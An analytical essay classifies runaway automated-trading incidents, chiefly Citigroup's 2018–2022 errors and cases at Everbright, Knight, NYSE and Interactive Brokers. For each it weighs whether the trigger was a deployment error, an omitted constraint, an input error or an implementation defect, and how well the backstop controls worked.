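Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the bank's London broker, had four trading incidents between May 2018 and May 2022, each with a different cause. The main source for all four is the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, covers only the last and largest incident. Citigroup settled both cases and paid about £61.6 million in total.

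Traders at the firm entered orders in PTE, an order management system. CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, split them into child orders, and a router called XSOR sent those to the exchanges.

### Half a trade in a closing auction

In May 2018, a client wanted to move its holdings in three stocks from another bank to Citigroup. To do this, Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number of shares in each stock at the day's closing price. For one stock, that number was 3,516,027, about one and a half times its average daily trading volume. The trader entered the orders with no price limit.

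The exchange rejected both the purchase and the sale of that share because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. CitiSmart could not check orders against such limits. The desk that dealt with rejected orders saw the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. It did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The trader had not told the desk that the two orders belonged together, and the desk's monitoring screen neither linked related orders nor ranked alerts by size. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

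The loss was about $1.35 for each of the 2 million shares. The full order was worth more than €20 million and the first part was worth less than that, so the share price was between €5.70 and €10. The loss per share was between a tenth and a fifth of that price.

The trader had a reason to leave out a price limit. With both orders in the auction, Citigroup would buy and sell at the same price, so that price didn't matter, and a limit might have left one side unfilled. The firm would surely have endorsed a rule to send neither order unless both could go, but none of its systems contained one. That rule was probably the omitted constraint, although a person completed the mistake by resending only half of the trade. The episode was barely a runaway incident, since a single order did the damage.

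Citigroup later added a check against the exchanges' size limits to CitiSmart and told traders to get a senior desk head's approval for orders without a price limit. The first change addresses what happened better than the second.

### A limit on the wrong baskets

In November 2020, a client sold Citigroup a basket of shares worth $12.5 million. A trader set up an offsetting basket in PTE as a hedge and fixed a reference price for it. The trader closed a pop-up warning, which traders saw often, that some orders carried a client's price limit. The hedge traded so slowly that the trader consulted a colleague, and they found that PTE had applied the reference price as a limit on every child order. They removed the limit, and the remaining shares traded normally.

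A software release had caused the problem, which led to a small loss. The release was meant to hold clients' orders to the clients' own limits, but it also applied to baskets that Citigroup traded for itself, and nobody had told the desk about the change.

This incident was the reverse of an omitted constraint, because the system had one limit too many. It was a deployment error if somebody switched on correct code for the wrong baskets, or an implementation defect if the code failed to tell the two kinds of basket apart. The Prudential Regulation Authority said the change was "inadvertently" made effective on the firm's own baskets, which fits a deployment error slightly better. The incident also illustrates why the seller of futures in May 2010 might have refused a price limit.

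### A duplicate check and a million orders

In January 2021, the business side of the firm asked technology staff to switch off some risk checks in the router, because CitiSmart already performed the same checks before orders got there. Because of a software bug, switching off one check on parent orders also switched off the check for duplicate child orders, a volume check and a price check, and nobody noticed for four months.

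In May, a client sent an order in a single share, and the router began to generate about 600 child orders a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal activity at 14:27. By 14:45, Citigroup's support staff had cancelled the parent order, and the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, that takes just under half an hour, so the stream probably began at about 14:15, some twelve minutes before the exchange noticed it. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alerts because the disabled check could not send any.

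The loss of the duplicate check was an implementation defect, much like the loss of the counter in Knight's Power Peg. But the missing check doesn't explain why the router started repeating itself. The router had apparently run without the check for four months before then, so something about that order, or the exchange's response to it, may have triggered the repetition. The Prudential Regulation Authority traces the incident only as far as the disabled control, as one would expect in a case about controls, so the trigger remains unknown.

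The original request also relied on the doubtful assumption that checks in CitiSmart made the router's own checks redundant. That was true only as long as nothing went wrong between the two systems, because a check in CitiSmart cannot catch a fault that arises later, in the router.

### Fifty-eight million units

On Monday 2 May 2022, trading in European shares was thin because London was closed for a public holiday. That morning, a client's trade in futures on the MSCI World index, which tracks shares worldwide, gave Citigroup exposure of about $1.1 billion. A trader on the Delta One desk, which sells products that follow the price of shares or indices, set out to hedge part of it by selling $58 million of European shares.

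A tool that traders used to work out the contents of such a basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader picked a ready-made index of European shares outside Britain in PTE and typed in the size by hand. PTE had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $446 billion (the notices give $444 billion), spread over 349 shares in 13 countries.

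The trader checked the size before going on, but looked at a field that multiplies the number of units by a reference price for the index. PTE takes that price from an outside data feed, which was down, and it used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who was expecting 58 million, clicked "Execute". Several other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 08:56, PTE opened a pop-up with 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time, so reading them all meant going through 40 screens. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and clicked the second without scrolling down. Sixty-five of the warnings came from hard blocks, which cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A last pop-up then showed that the remaining orders totalled about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

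That figure was about 3,400 times the intended amount. This last click is the hardest step to understand. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that the design of the pop-ups may have trained traders to dismiss them. The November 2020 incident offers some support for this, since the trader in that case also closed an accurate warning of a kind that appeared often.

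| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected on arrival in CitiSmart | 7 | $7bn |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

CitiSmart rejected seven orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, which brought the total stopped before trading to $255 billion. The other $189 billion went to a VWAP algorithm, which spreads a sale over the day. This limited the damage, because the algorithm sold less than 1 percent of that amount in the first 14 minutes.

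At 09:07, the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The screen showed a fast-growing $800 million bet on falling prices, when it should have shown that the desk would gain about $1.1 billion if share prices doubled. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount.

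The index the trader had picked fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. Nordic markets fell further, by about 6.5 percent in Denmark, 7 percent in Finland and 8 percent in Sweden, according to Nasdaq Stockholm (2024), which fined Citigroup's German affiliate 6 million kronor. The exchange found that the drops lasted about seven minutes. BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reports that the exchange had volatility guards for individual shares. These evidently did not prevent the wider fall.

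Unlike the options exchanges in Goldman's case, Nasdaq reviewed the trades and saw no reason to cancel them (investingLive, *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash*, 2022). Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4 percent of the value of the shares it sold.

The trigger was an input error. If the trader had typed the same number into the other field, the same software would have sold $58 million of shares over the day. The price of −1 was a separate fault that did not trigger the sales but invalidated the only check the trader made.

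### Does a backstop work whatever the trigger?

The blocks that worked on 2 May support the idea that a backstop works whatever the trigger. PTE cancelled any order for more than $2 billion or more than 200 million shares, and would have cancelled the same orders if a bug or a corrupted settings file had inflated the basket. CitiSmart also suspended orders when messages came too fast, which accounted for most of the 242 suspensions. Neither control required anyone to know that a trader had used the wrong field.

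Other controls were missing, did not apply to this order, or were set too loosely. Citigroup changed all of those in the table within two weeks.

| Control | On 2 May 2022 | Effect that day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block on the value of one order | $2bn | Cancelled some of the 58 orders | $250m |
| Hard block on the value of a basket | None in London, $4bn in New York | None | $4bn in London too |
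| Hard block on an order's share of average daily volume | 95%, but not for orders sent to the algorithms | None | 95% for those orders too |
| Suspension after a price move | 15% | Suspended 8 orders worth $2.4bn | 5% |

The intended sale averaged about $166,000 for each of the 349 stocks. The $2 billion limit on a single order was 12,000 times that amount. The new limit of $250 million is still 1,500 times that amount, and if each of the 291 orders that got past PTE had been just under it, they would have totaled $73 billion. Guarding against a mistake in the size of a whole basket therefore requires a limit on the basket's total value.

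The New York desk had had such a limit since May 2013. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled everything before it reached the algorithm. This seems right, but London did have a soft block on baskets over $100 million. It triggered that morning, but PTE had no index price to calculate the total from, so the warning, at the bottom of the list of 711, stated only that the total could not be found. The missing index price undermined both the trader's own check and the warning that might have corrected it.

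A hard block that used the same calculation would have had no total to compare with $4 billion. The soft block triggered anyway, so PTE presumably treated a missing total as a breach, and a hard block built the same way would have cancelled the basket. It would also have cancelled a correct basket of $58 million for as long as the price was missing. That would have left the trader without a hedge on a morning when the usual alternative was also down, and firms make blocks soft to avoid problems like this.

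A $4 billion limit would also miss smaller versions of the same mistake. A trader who wants to sell $500,000 of shares but types 500,000 units creates a basket worth $3.84 billion, which is below the limit but more than twice what Citigroup sold on 2 May. The block on daily volume might not catch it either, because each order would be about 116 times smaller than the corresponding order that day.

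PTE already cancelled orders for more than 95 percent of a share's average daily volume, but only if they went to the market without passing through CitiSmart's algorithms. According to the FCA, the same limit would have cancelled every order in the 2 May basket. Orders bound for the algorithms faced only a soft block at 30 percent, which the trader overrode along with the others.

The control on price moves failed because its setting was out of date. It suspended trading in a share once the price had moved by a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. The desk that ran the control had raised this limit from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it for more than two years. The Prudential Regulation Authority thought a 5 percent limit would have greatly reduced the sale. It would not have prevented the sale entirely, because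 the control acts only after a price has moved, and the index as a whole fell by less than 5 percent.

The responsible desk had chosen that setting, so it was not a deployment error, and an audit comparing installed settings with approved ones would have found nothing wrong. Such an audit would have caught unapproved changes to another of the firm's systems, which quoted prices to clients. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed that system's maximum trade value about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the committee approval that the firm's policy required. The traders did not know they needed approval.

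The basket limit would not have helped in any of the three earlier incidents. In 2021, the router sent the million child orders after any check on the size of the client's order. In November 2020, the problem was too little trading, and a block can only reduce trading further. In May 2018, a backstop helped cause the harm. The exchange's €20 million limit correctly rejected two orders that would have been harmless together, and Citigroup's staff then sent one of them again.

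So a backstop works whatever the trigger only if the harm shows up in what it measures, it sits later in the chain than the fault, and it does not depend on the same code or data as the controls it supports. The router's three lost checks failed the last condition, because one bug removed them all.

### The people watching

Two teams were supposed to back up the automatic controls by watching for trouble. The first, which had had a vacant post for a year, was on scheduled leave on 2 May and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the orders arrived. Within six seconds of the basket reaching CitiSmart, the covering desk had received 284 on-screen alerts about orders over $25 million, visibly linked to a single trader. The desk did not pass them on. It was busy with clients asking why the market was falling, and it phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to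 find out.

The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, and followed up four hours later. At an even pace, the algorithm would have sold about $100 million a minute, so a phone call to the trader within two minutes would have limited the sale to roughly $200 million.

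These failures also affected Citigroup's German affiliate, which had handed its monitoring of algorithmic trading to London (Markets Media, *German Regulator Fines Citi for ‘Fat Finger’ Trades*, 2024). The German regulator, BaFin, fined the affiliate €12.975 million for lacking effective thresholds and controls against erroneous orders (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody in the region reviewed whether traders were right to override soft blocks, and warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market. That same month, the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup replied in March 2021, acknowledging weaknesses on all 11 of the points raised and listing 59 fixes. It carried out much of this work, but it tested its controls one system at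 a time and never followed a mistaken order from entry to exchange to see what would happen after a trader overrode a warning.

### Is a missing backstop an omitted constraint?

The basket limit that London lacked looks very much like an omitted constraint. The evidence that the owner would have endorsed it is better than for the futures seller of 2010, because Citigroup had used the same limit on the same kind of desk in New York for nine years. The FCA based its fine on the revenue that the London desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York got its block. The limit would also have interfered little with normal trading, since a $4 billion basket must be rare on a desk that meant this one to be $58 million.

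A designer of trading systems could add that typing mistakes are part of normal use. If a screen has two adjacent fields for size, one in dollars and one in units worth thousands of dollars each, its designer should expect a trader to confuse them one day. On this view, the mistaken entry was foreseeable, the approved system couldn't handle it, and the real fault was the missing limit.

The counterargument is that nobody would have needed a basket limit if the trader had correctly entered $58 million, whereas the 2010 program caused harm while following exactly the instruction its user intended.

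Counting missing backstops as omitted constraints would also make the category nearly useless, because it would no longer distinguish a faulty instruction from a faulty installation. Knight's failure would qualify because the firm had no automatic capital threshold. Most other failures would qualify too, since an incident that becomes public has usually got past some identifiable control. Missing backstops and omitted constraints also need different repairs. A price limit on an order changes how that order trades in an ordinary falling market, whereas a basket limit has no effect until something else goes wrong.

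The second argument is stronger for classifying what started an incident, so 2 May 2022 counts as an input error. But the first argument still has merit, because the same labels can also describe a backstop's failure. London's blocks were a designed system that worked largely as designed but lacked a limit the firm valued elsewhere, so they had an omitted constraint. The router's checks in 2021 had an implementation defect. The auditors of 2020 also found a deployment error in a backstop, where technology staff had still not installed a change to a limit six months after the request.

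The FCA found that Citigroup had not rolled out the New York block to London's version of PTE. Neither regulator says whether managers had approved the block for London and nobody installed it, which would be a deployment error in the backstop, or whether nobody ever proposed it, which would be an omission.

### Controls at other firms

The crash of 2022 led regulators to examine other firms' blocks. ESMA (2024), the European Union's markets regulator, and its national counterparts began checking controls on outgoing orders. The non-binding guidance that followed, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), defines a hard block as one that a trader cannot bypass, even by splitting the order. It recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. That would stop a single click from dismissing hundreds of warnings. Re-entry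 might not have prevented the error on 2 May, because the trader believed that 58 million was the right number and could have typed it into the same field again. Asking the trader for the order's value in dollars would have been a better test.

ESMA also expects firms to limit parent orders as well as child orders, and to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent. The second check addresses the kind of failure Knight had, but it would not have helped in 2022, when the child orders were correctly split from a mistaken parent order.

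The British FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It found adequate controls on outgoing orders at all ten. Most firms had documented procedures for installing algorithms, and firms typically introduced algorithms slowly, sometimes starting with small pilot trades. Most of the weaknesses were in how firms managed their controls. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for a control, compliance staff did not understand how the controls worked, or testing covered too narrow a range of market conditions. Some had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for testing and installing algorithms.

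These results are encouraging but limited. Ten firms are a small sample, and possibly none of them resembles a bank like Citigroup, where orders from clients and several desks pass through a chain of systems. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, and did not report testing their controls by sending mistaken orders through their systems. In November 2020, Citigroup's own auditors judged its key automatic checks on outgoing orders to be well designed and effective, but two months later a bug switched some of them off.

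The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. The FCA had made no further requests for data by September 2025.

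## Incidents that fit neither category cleanly

The regulators who examined Citigroup's 2022 sale knew what the trader intended and typed, and how the firm had set its blocks on orders. Other incidents are harder to classify because one of these facts is unknown, or because the approved system no longer suited the market it traded in.

### Everbright and a limit the software ignored

On 16 August 2013, the Shanghai Composite Index rose by almost 6 percent in about two minutes as Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, bought shares with its own money. One of its desks profited from gaps between the price of a fund tracking 180 Shanghai shares and the prices of those shares, which it bought in baskets.

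Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a Chinese teaching case on internal controls, reproduces Everbright's own account. The desk sent three groups of orders that morning, none worth more than 2 million yuan (about $330,000). Then, within two seconds of 11:05:08, its order generator produced 26,082 unintended market orders. Everbright blamed a defect in the generator that could cause this in certain circumstances. In total, Everbright ordered 23.4 billion yuan of shares and bought 7.27 billion (about $1.2 billion).

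Before trading began, a reviewer entered the desk's limit for the day, 80 million yuan. The orders came to about 290 times that amount. They went through because a second program, which sent orders to the exchange, did not properly check market orders against the money available. China's securities regulator, the CSRC, listed "program call errors and quota control failure" in a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. The regulator's first investigation found no human error, according to the South China Morning Post.

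On this evidence, both the trigger and the backstop's failure were implementation defects. But the company that supplied the second program told reporters that its job was only to carry out Everbright's strategy. If the contract did not require a check on market orders, the program met its specification, and the specification omitted the check. The limit the reviewer entered that morning is good evidence against this reading, because it suggests the reviewer expected the software to enforce it.

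The code might have settled the matter, but Zhang cites press reports that Everbright's programmers changed it four times that night, perhaps to shift the blame to the supplier. This matters more for dividing the blame between the two companies than for classifying the incident, because in either case the system did not do what the desk expected.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange was badly placed to stop the error. Its *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16* explains that every order complied with the exchange's rules on price and size. Each order could trade only at the five best prices on offer, but thousands in a row still pushed prices up. The exchange can check sales against investors' shareholdings, but it cannot see buyers' money, so it leaves the check on purchases to brokers and banks. The exchange added that a wrong price is fairly easy to spot, whereas a quantity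 that looks wrong may be what the buyer wants. This difference helps explain why US exchanges cancelled many of Goldman's one-dollar options trades while Everbright's purchases stood.

### Infinium's two hours of testing

On 3 February 2010, an algorithm at Infinium Capital Management, a Chicago trading firm, sent 6,767 orders for crude oil futures in about three seconds. Each order was for a single contract, so no limit on order size could have blocked them. Within 24 seconds, Infinium had bought 4,612 contracts, covering about $355 million of oil.

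CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* against Brookes, the Infinium employee who developed the algorithm, attributes the orders to an error in a configuration file during "live-testing". A separate *Notice of Disciplinary Action* against the firm describes testing rules that required trading in a simulated market and six to eight weeks of tests on past data. According to Computerworld's *Rushed software testing results in unprecedented fine for futures giant Infinium*, the firm tested one algorithm for less than two hours before running it live. CME fined Infinium $850,000 for this and other problems in 2009 and 2010.

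Infinium's program read the file whenever it ran, so the file was part of the installation, unlike a number that a trader types for one order. This suggests a deployment error. But a deployment error also requires an approved version to compare with, and this algorithm had not gone through the tests the firm required for approval.

The approved state was probably "not running", so any live trading by the algorithm departed from it. Knight's Power Peg is similar, since Knight had not approved it in any form by 2012. If a manager had waived the tests, the label would be less certain, because the algorithm and its file would have been approved together, including the mistake, and the fault would be closer to an implementation defect.

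### Merrill Lynch's five-million-share limit

Merrill Lynch had a limit on order size, and the limit apparently worked as its staff had set it. The broker's orders still disrupted US markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). Shares in Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys each fell 99 percent and recovered within seconds.

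For one stock, Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, although only about 79,000 shares traded a day. A trader who wanted 1,000 shares could have typed three extra zeros without reaching the limit. Some trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

The SEC's announcement covers Merrill's controls but not what produced the erroneous orders, so the triggers are unknown. The fault in the backstop was in effect an omitted constraint, because a limit that no likely mistake would reach protects no better than having none. Merrill chose its limits and may have accepted the risk, which is plausible for the first few disruptions but much less so for the fifteenth, because by then the firm had what the SEC called "multiple red flags". Merrill's later cut to 50,000 shares also suggests that it could do business under a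 limit 500 times tighter, though this evidence is weaker because the cut came after an investigation had begun.

A fixed number of shares is a poor limit to apply to every stock. An order for 50,000 shares is tiny in a stock that trades 50 million a day, but it is 63 percent of a day's trading in the stock that trades 79,000. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, one platform carried orders from the firm's share and derivatives businesses and from electronic clients. Limits loose enough for the largest orders would have been useless for thinly traded stocks. A limit set as a percentage of daily volume, like one of Citigroup's, avoids this problem.

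### Messages that feed on themselves

In February 2026, the Chicago Board of Trade, part of CME Group, fined the trading firm Hertshten Group $95,000. Sikder (2026), in *Looping Messages Trigger CBOT Fine for Proprietary Trading Firm Hertshten Group*, reports that the firm and analysts at its Indian subsidiary had sent repeated, "looping" messages before the market opened. The messages affected opening prices in futures on a US interest rate, triggered automatic circuit breakers and forced exchange staff to step in. The exchange found poor supervision. The incident cannot be classified because it is not publicly known whether a program looped by itself or people kept repeating the messages.

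CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2017) describes a trader named Kim who ran two automated strategies at once before the market opened. One of them should not have been running at that hour, and together they sent so many messages that quoted prices flickered. This was probably a mild deployment error, because one strategy was running outside its approved conditions.

In the second case, a safety device started the trouble. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2021), an automated system at the firm CPT reached its maximum permitted loss on 15 September 2019, which activated a liquidation algorithm meant to reduce the firm's positions. Using late data, the algorithm repeatedly bought and sold too many oil and fuel futures, causing swings in prices and volume.

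Late data can cause this. Suppose a program holds 100 contracts and its target is zero, but its position data is one order out of date.

| Order | Position the program sees | What it does | True position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Sells 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | Sells 100 | −100 |
| 3 | 0 | Nothing | −100 |
| 4 | −100 | Buys 100 | 0 |
| 5 | −100 | Buys 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | Nothing | 100 |

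After the sixth order, the program is back where it started, and the cycle repeats for as long as the program runs. If the data are two orders late, the swings grow, and the position goes from 100 contracts to −200, then 400, then −700. The sell algorithm of 2010 needed other traders to resell its contracts before its own volume could speed it up, but this program needs only its own trades.

CPT's case could be an input error or an omitted constraint, depending on why its algorithm received out-of-date positions. CME's notice does not say how long the delay was. Some delay is normal in a busy market, and designers should expect it. If this delay was ordinary, the algorithm was receiving the kind of data its owners intended, and the fault was an omitted constraint. A suitable constraint would be never to sell more contracts in total than the firm held at the start, which the program could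 enforce by counting its own sales instead of relying on the late data. If the data feed had broken down, the case would be better classed as an input error.

The case also shows that a safeguard can trigger harm. The loss limit worked, but the liquidation program it activated did the damage. CPT had no risk or position checks on that program's orders before they went out, perhaps because firms tend to think of a liquidation program as a control rather than as something that needs its own controls.

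### The exchange that skipped its auctions

On the evening of 23 January 2023, staff at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. Afterward, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), they sent the shutdown commands to the primary system, which was already off, so the backup stayed on. An automated check failed at about 11 p.m., partly because the backup was still running and partly because the maintenance was incomplete. Staff knew about the incomplete maintenance, assumed it was the only cause, and marked the check as resolved.

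The primary system started soon after midnight. At 1:01 a.m., it and the backup began competing to connect to the data feed that combines quotes from all US exchanges. The backup connected first for 2,824 of the 3,421 securities listed on the NYSE, and it sent a leftover quote for each, with a price and quantity of zero. The NYSE normally publishes no quote for a security until after its opening auction, which sets the day's first price. After a restart, the primary system therefore treated any quote published that day for a security as a sign that that security's auction was over.

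Staff found that both systems were running, shut down the backup at 1:48 and restarted the primary system. The restart cleared the false information from its memory, but another NYSE system had kept a copy and sent it again. At 9:30, the primary system skipped the auctions in all 2,824 securities and went straight to continuous trading.

In 84 securities, the first trades took place far from the prevailing price. Those trades set the price bands outside which US markets must pause trading, so quotes at normal prices triggered pauses almost at once. At 9:48, the NYSE was still telling members that all systems were operational, and it did not learn of the missed auctions until about 10:09. More than 4,000 trades were later undone. The NYSE paid over $5.77 million in claims, and in March 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

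The failing system belonged to an exchange rather than a trader, but the incident fits the definition of a runaway well enough, because the NYSE would have stopped the opening at once if it had noticed the problem. The trigger is harder to classify. By 9:30, the approved system had been running alone for seven hours, and anyone comparing it with the approved version would have found nothing wrong. Only its data were wrong, so the trigger looks like an input error.

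"Deployment error" is still the better label, because the false data came from a backup system that should have been off. But correcting a deployment error may not undo its effects. Here, staff restored the right installation long before the market opened but left the bad data in place.

The primary system also relied on the assumption that a published quote meant a completed auction. The NYSE has since removed that assumption by having the system keep its own record of auctions. The exchange also added a direct check that the auctions have run and now requires a second person to approve any override of a failed health check.

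### Oil below zero

The incidents so far involve a fault in a program, a setting or an installation, but in April 2020 the broker Interactive Brokers lost money largely because the market had changed. The price of oil for delivery in May fell below zero on 20 April, as holders of futures paid others to take the contracts, and settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) describes two failures in the broker's systems.

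A filter on market data rejected negative oil prices as errors. For 22 minutes, customers who had bet on rising prices could not see the real price or enter orders to close their positions. The system that normally sells a customer's positions when the account runs short of money did not receive the negative prices either, so it overvalued those accounts and did not sell their positions. This is the reverse of a runaway incident, because an automated system failed to act when its owner would have wanted it to.

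The second failure concerned margin, the deposit a customer needs to open a position. Interactive Brokers normally required $8,462.50 per contract that day, but for one type of contract its software capped the deposit at the contract's full value. At $2.50 a barrel, a contract for 1,000 barrels is worth $2,500, so a customer with $8,462.50 could buy three contracts instead of one. The cap is safe if prices cannot fall below zero, because the buyer can lose no more than $2,500 per contract. At the settlement price, the buyer lost $40,130 on each contract, or about $120,000 on all three.

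Interactive Brokers compensated 272 customers for more than $82.57 million of losses and paid a $1.75 million penalty. The CFTC called the margin problem a "latent flaw", which might mean a coding mistake, but capping margin at a contract's full value looks like a deliberate rule from when negative prices seemed impossible.

CME Group published notices about negative oil prices on 3, 8 and 15 April. Interactive Brokers had started changing its code and testing the changes, but had not put them into operation by 20 April. This was not a deployment error, because the old version was still the approved one during testing. Infinium, by contrast, got into trouble by skipping tests. Its standard of six to eight weeks of testing would have been far too slow for Interactive Brokers, which had 17 days between the first notice and 20 April.

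### India's new closing auction

On 3 August 2026, India changed how its stock exchanges set closing prices. Closing prices had been averages of trades in the last half hour, and they now come from an auction at the end of the day. A program that spread its orders over the last half hour to match the old closing price would not reliably match the new one.

On the second day, the same shares closed at noticeably different prices on India's two main exchanges, the NSE and the BSE. Analysts quoted in IANS's *NSE-BSE Price Gaps Spark Debate Over New Closing Mechanism* (2026) blamed the weekly expiry of derivatives and the new method of closing them. The chairman of SEBI, India's market regulator, said he had seen no manipulation and that the difficulty was in understanding the new system (The Pioneer's *No manipulation observed in closing auction sessions* (2026)). He also mentioned concerns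 that some systems had not been updated (Moneycontrol Hindi's *Closing Auction Session* (2026)). By late August, SEBI had no immediate plans for changes (WebIndia123's *SEBI not seeing any changes to Closing Auction Session right now* (2026)).

In October, the NSE's chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, held traders responsible and thought they should retrain their algorithms instead of asking SEBI to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). He runs one of the exchanges concerned, so he has an interest in that explanation. Free Press Journal's *Closing Auction Session* (2026) argues that a reform of this size needed stronger testing and deeper liquidity. No public account traces the price gaps to a particular program, so there is no incident to classify yet. If Chauhan is right, the programs, like the oil price filter, worked as approved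 in a market that had changed.

### Does an outdated assumption count as an omitted constraint?

An omitted constraint is defined as a limit that the owner "would have endorsed beforehand", but the definition does not specify a date. If "beforehand" means the day of approval, Interactive Brokers omitted nothing, because whoever approved the price filter would have been right to reject negative prices, which at the time almost certainly meant bad data. If it means the day before the harm, the incident counts because the broker had already accepted the need for a change, but so would almost any out-of-date system.

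The earlier date protects better against hindsight, but it lets a firm approve a program once, ignore all later news, and never be guilty of an omission. A firm that keeps a program running is in effect approving it again every day. So it seems best to use the last date on which the owner could have made the change, and to count only what the owner knew or had been told by then.

Under this rule, the margin cap probably became an omitted constraint during April 2020. The missing limit was simply to charge the normal deposit whatever the contract was worth, and the broker deployed it the day after the crash. The price filter still does not qualify, because it was an excess constraint, like the price limit that stalled Citigroup's hedge in 2020. It belongs in a separate borderline category for changed circumstances, along with any failure that comes without warning.

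The 2010 sale also rested on an assumption that failed, but it does not belong there. High volume had accompanied panics before, notably in October 1987, so the fund group could have known from the start that volume was sometimes a bad guide to liquidity. The original instruction needs a limit if an assumption is already unreliable on the day of approval, while an assumption that holds until the market changes needs a review when news of the change arrives. Citigroup's 15 percent setting needed such a review too.

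The rule is weak because people can disagree about what counts as being told. The title of CME's 3 April 2020 notice mentioned "price and strike eligibility flags", which a busy manager could easily have overlooked. The title of the 8 April notice referred to a potential "negative underlying", and the title of the 15 April notice offered firms a chance to test their systems with negative prices. Interactive Brokers had 17, 12 or 5 days to make the change, depending on which notice one counts.

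## Which kind of failure is more common in trading

AI safety researchers have good reason to expect omitted constraints, because nobody who writes an objective can list everything the system might damage while pursuing it. Such an omission can go unnoticed for years, until conditions change. Engineers who run online services have equally good reason to expect deployment errors. Working software usually keeps working unless somebody changes it, and new program versions and configuration changes together triggered about two-thirds of the outages in Google's internal records.

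These expectations conflict less than they seem to. The AI researchers worry mostly about how much harm a capable system could do with an incomplete objective, and less about how often ordinary software fails. The engineers count service interruptions, and a program can do harm without causing one. Still, the two views imply different timing. If omitted constraints are the main problem, programs that nobody has changed recently should run away when markets behave unusually, whereas if deployment errors are, incidents should follow soon after changes to live systems.

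### Eleven incidents

The table covers runaway incidents for which a published account explains at least part of the mechanism. "Probably" marks a trigger that depends on a disputed or missing fact.

| Date | Incident | Trigger | Backstop | Loss, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Feb 2010 | Infinium's oil orders | Probably a deployment error | Order size limits could not stop one-contract orders | – |
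| 6 May 2010 | Sale of 75,000 E-Minis | Probably an omitted constraint | The exchange paused trading for five seconds | $16.5m (estimate) |
| Oct 2011 | Knight's quotes from test data | Probably a deployment error | No general check on erroneous orders | $7.5m |
| 1 Aug 2012 | Knight's order router | Deployment error | The position limit had no link to order entry | $460m |
| 16 Aug 2013 | Everbright's share purchases | Probably an implementation defect | Software ignored the day's limit | – |
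| 20 Aug 2013 | Goldman's one-dollar options | Probably a deployment error | An employee lifted the circuit breakers | $38m |
| May 2018 | Citigroup's closing auction | Probably an omitted constraint | The exchange rejected both orders, but staff sent part of one again | $2.7m |
| 15 Sept 2019 | CPT's liquidation program | Omitted constraint or input error | No checks on that program's orders | – |
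| May 2021 | Citigroup's million child orders | Unknown | A bug had disabled the duplicate check | – |
| 2 May 2022 | Citigroup's mistaken basket | Input error | Hard blocks cancelled $248bn, but none covered the whole basket | $48m |
| 24 Jan 2023 | NYSE's skipped auctions | Probably a deployment error | Staff marked a failed check as resolved | $5.8m |

Five of the 11 incidents began with deployment errors and two with omitted constraints. One began with an input error and one with an implementation defect, and the other two remain unresolved. Citigroup's 2021 incident only partly meets the rule, because the published account explains why the check failed but not why the router began repeating an order.

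The deployment errors fit the engineers' expectation about timing very well. Each came within days of a change to a live system, and Goldman's came the morning after. The omitted constraints fit the other expectation less well. The 2010 futures sale took place in a nervous market, but Citigroup's 2018 trade went wrong because of the size of the order, not the state of the market.

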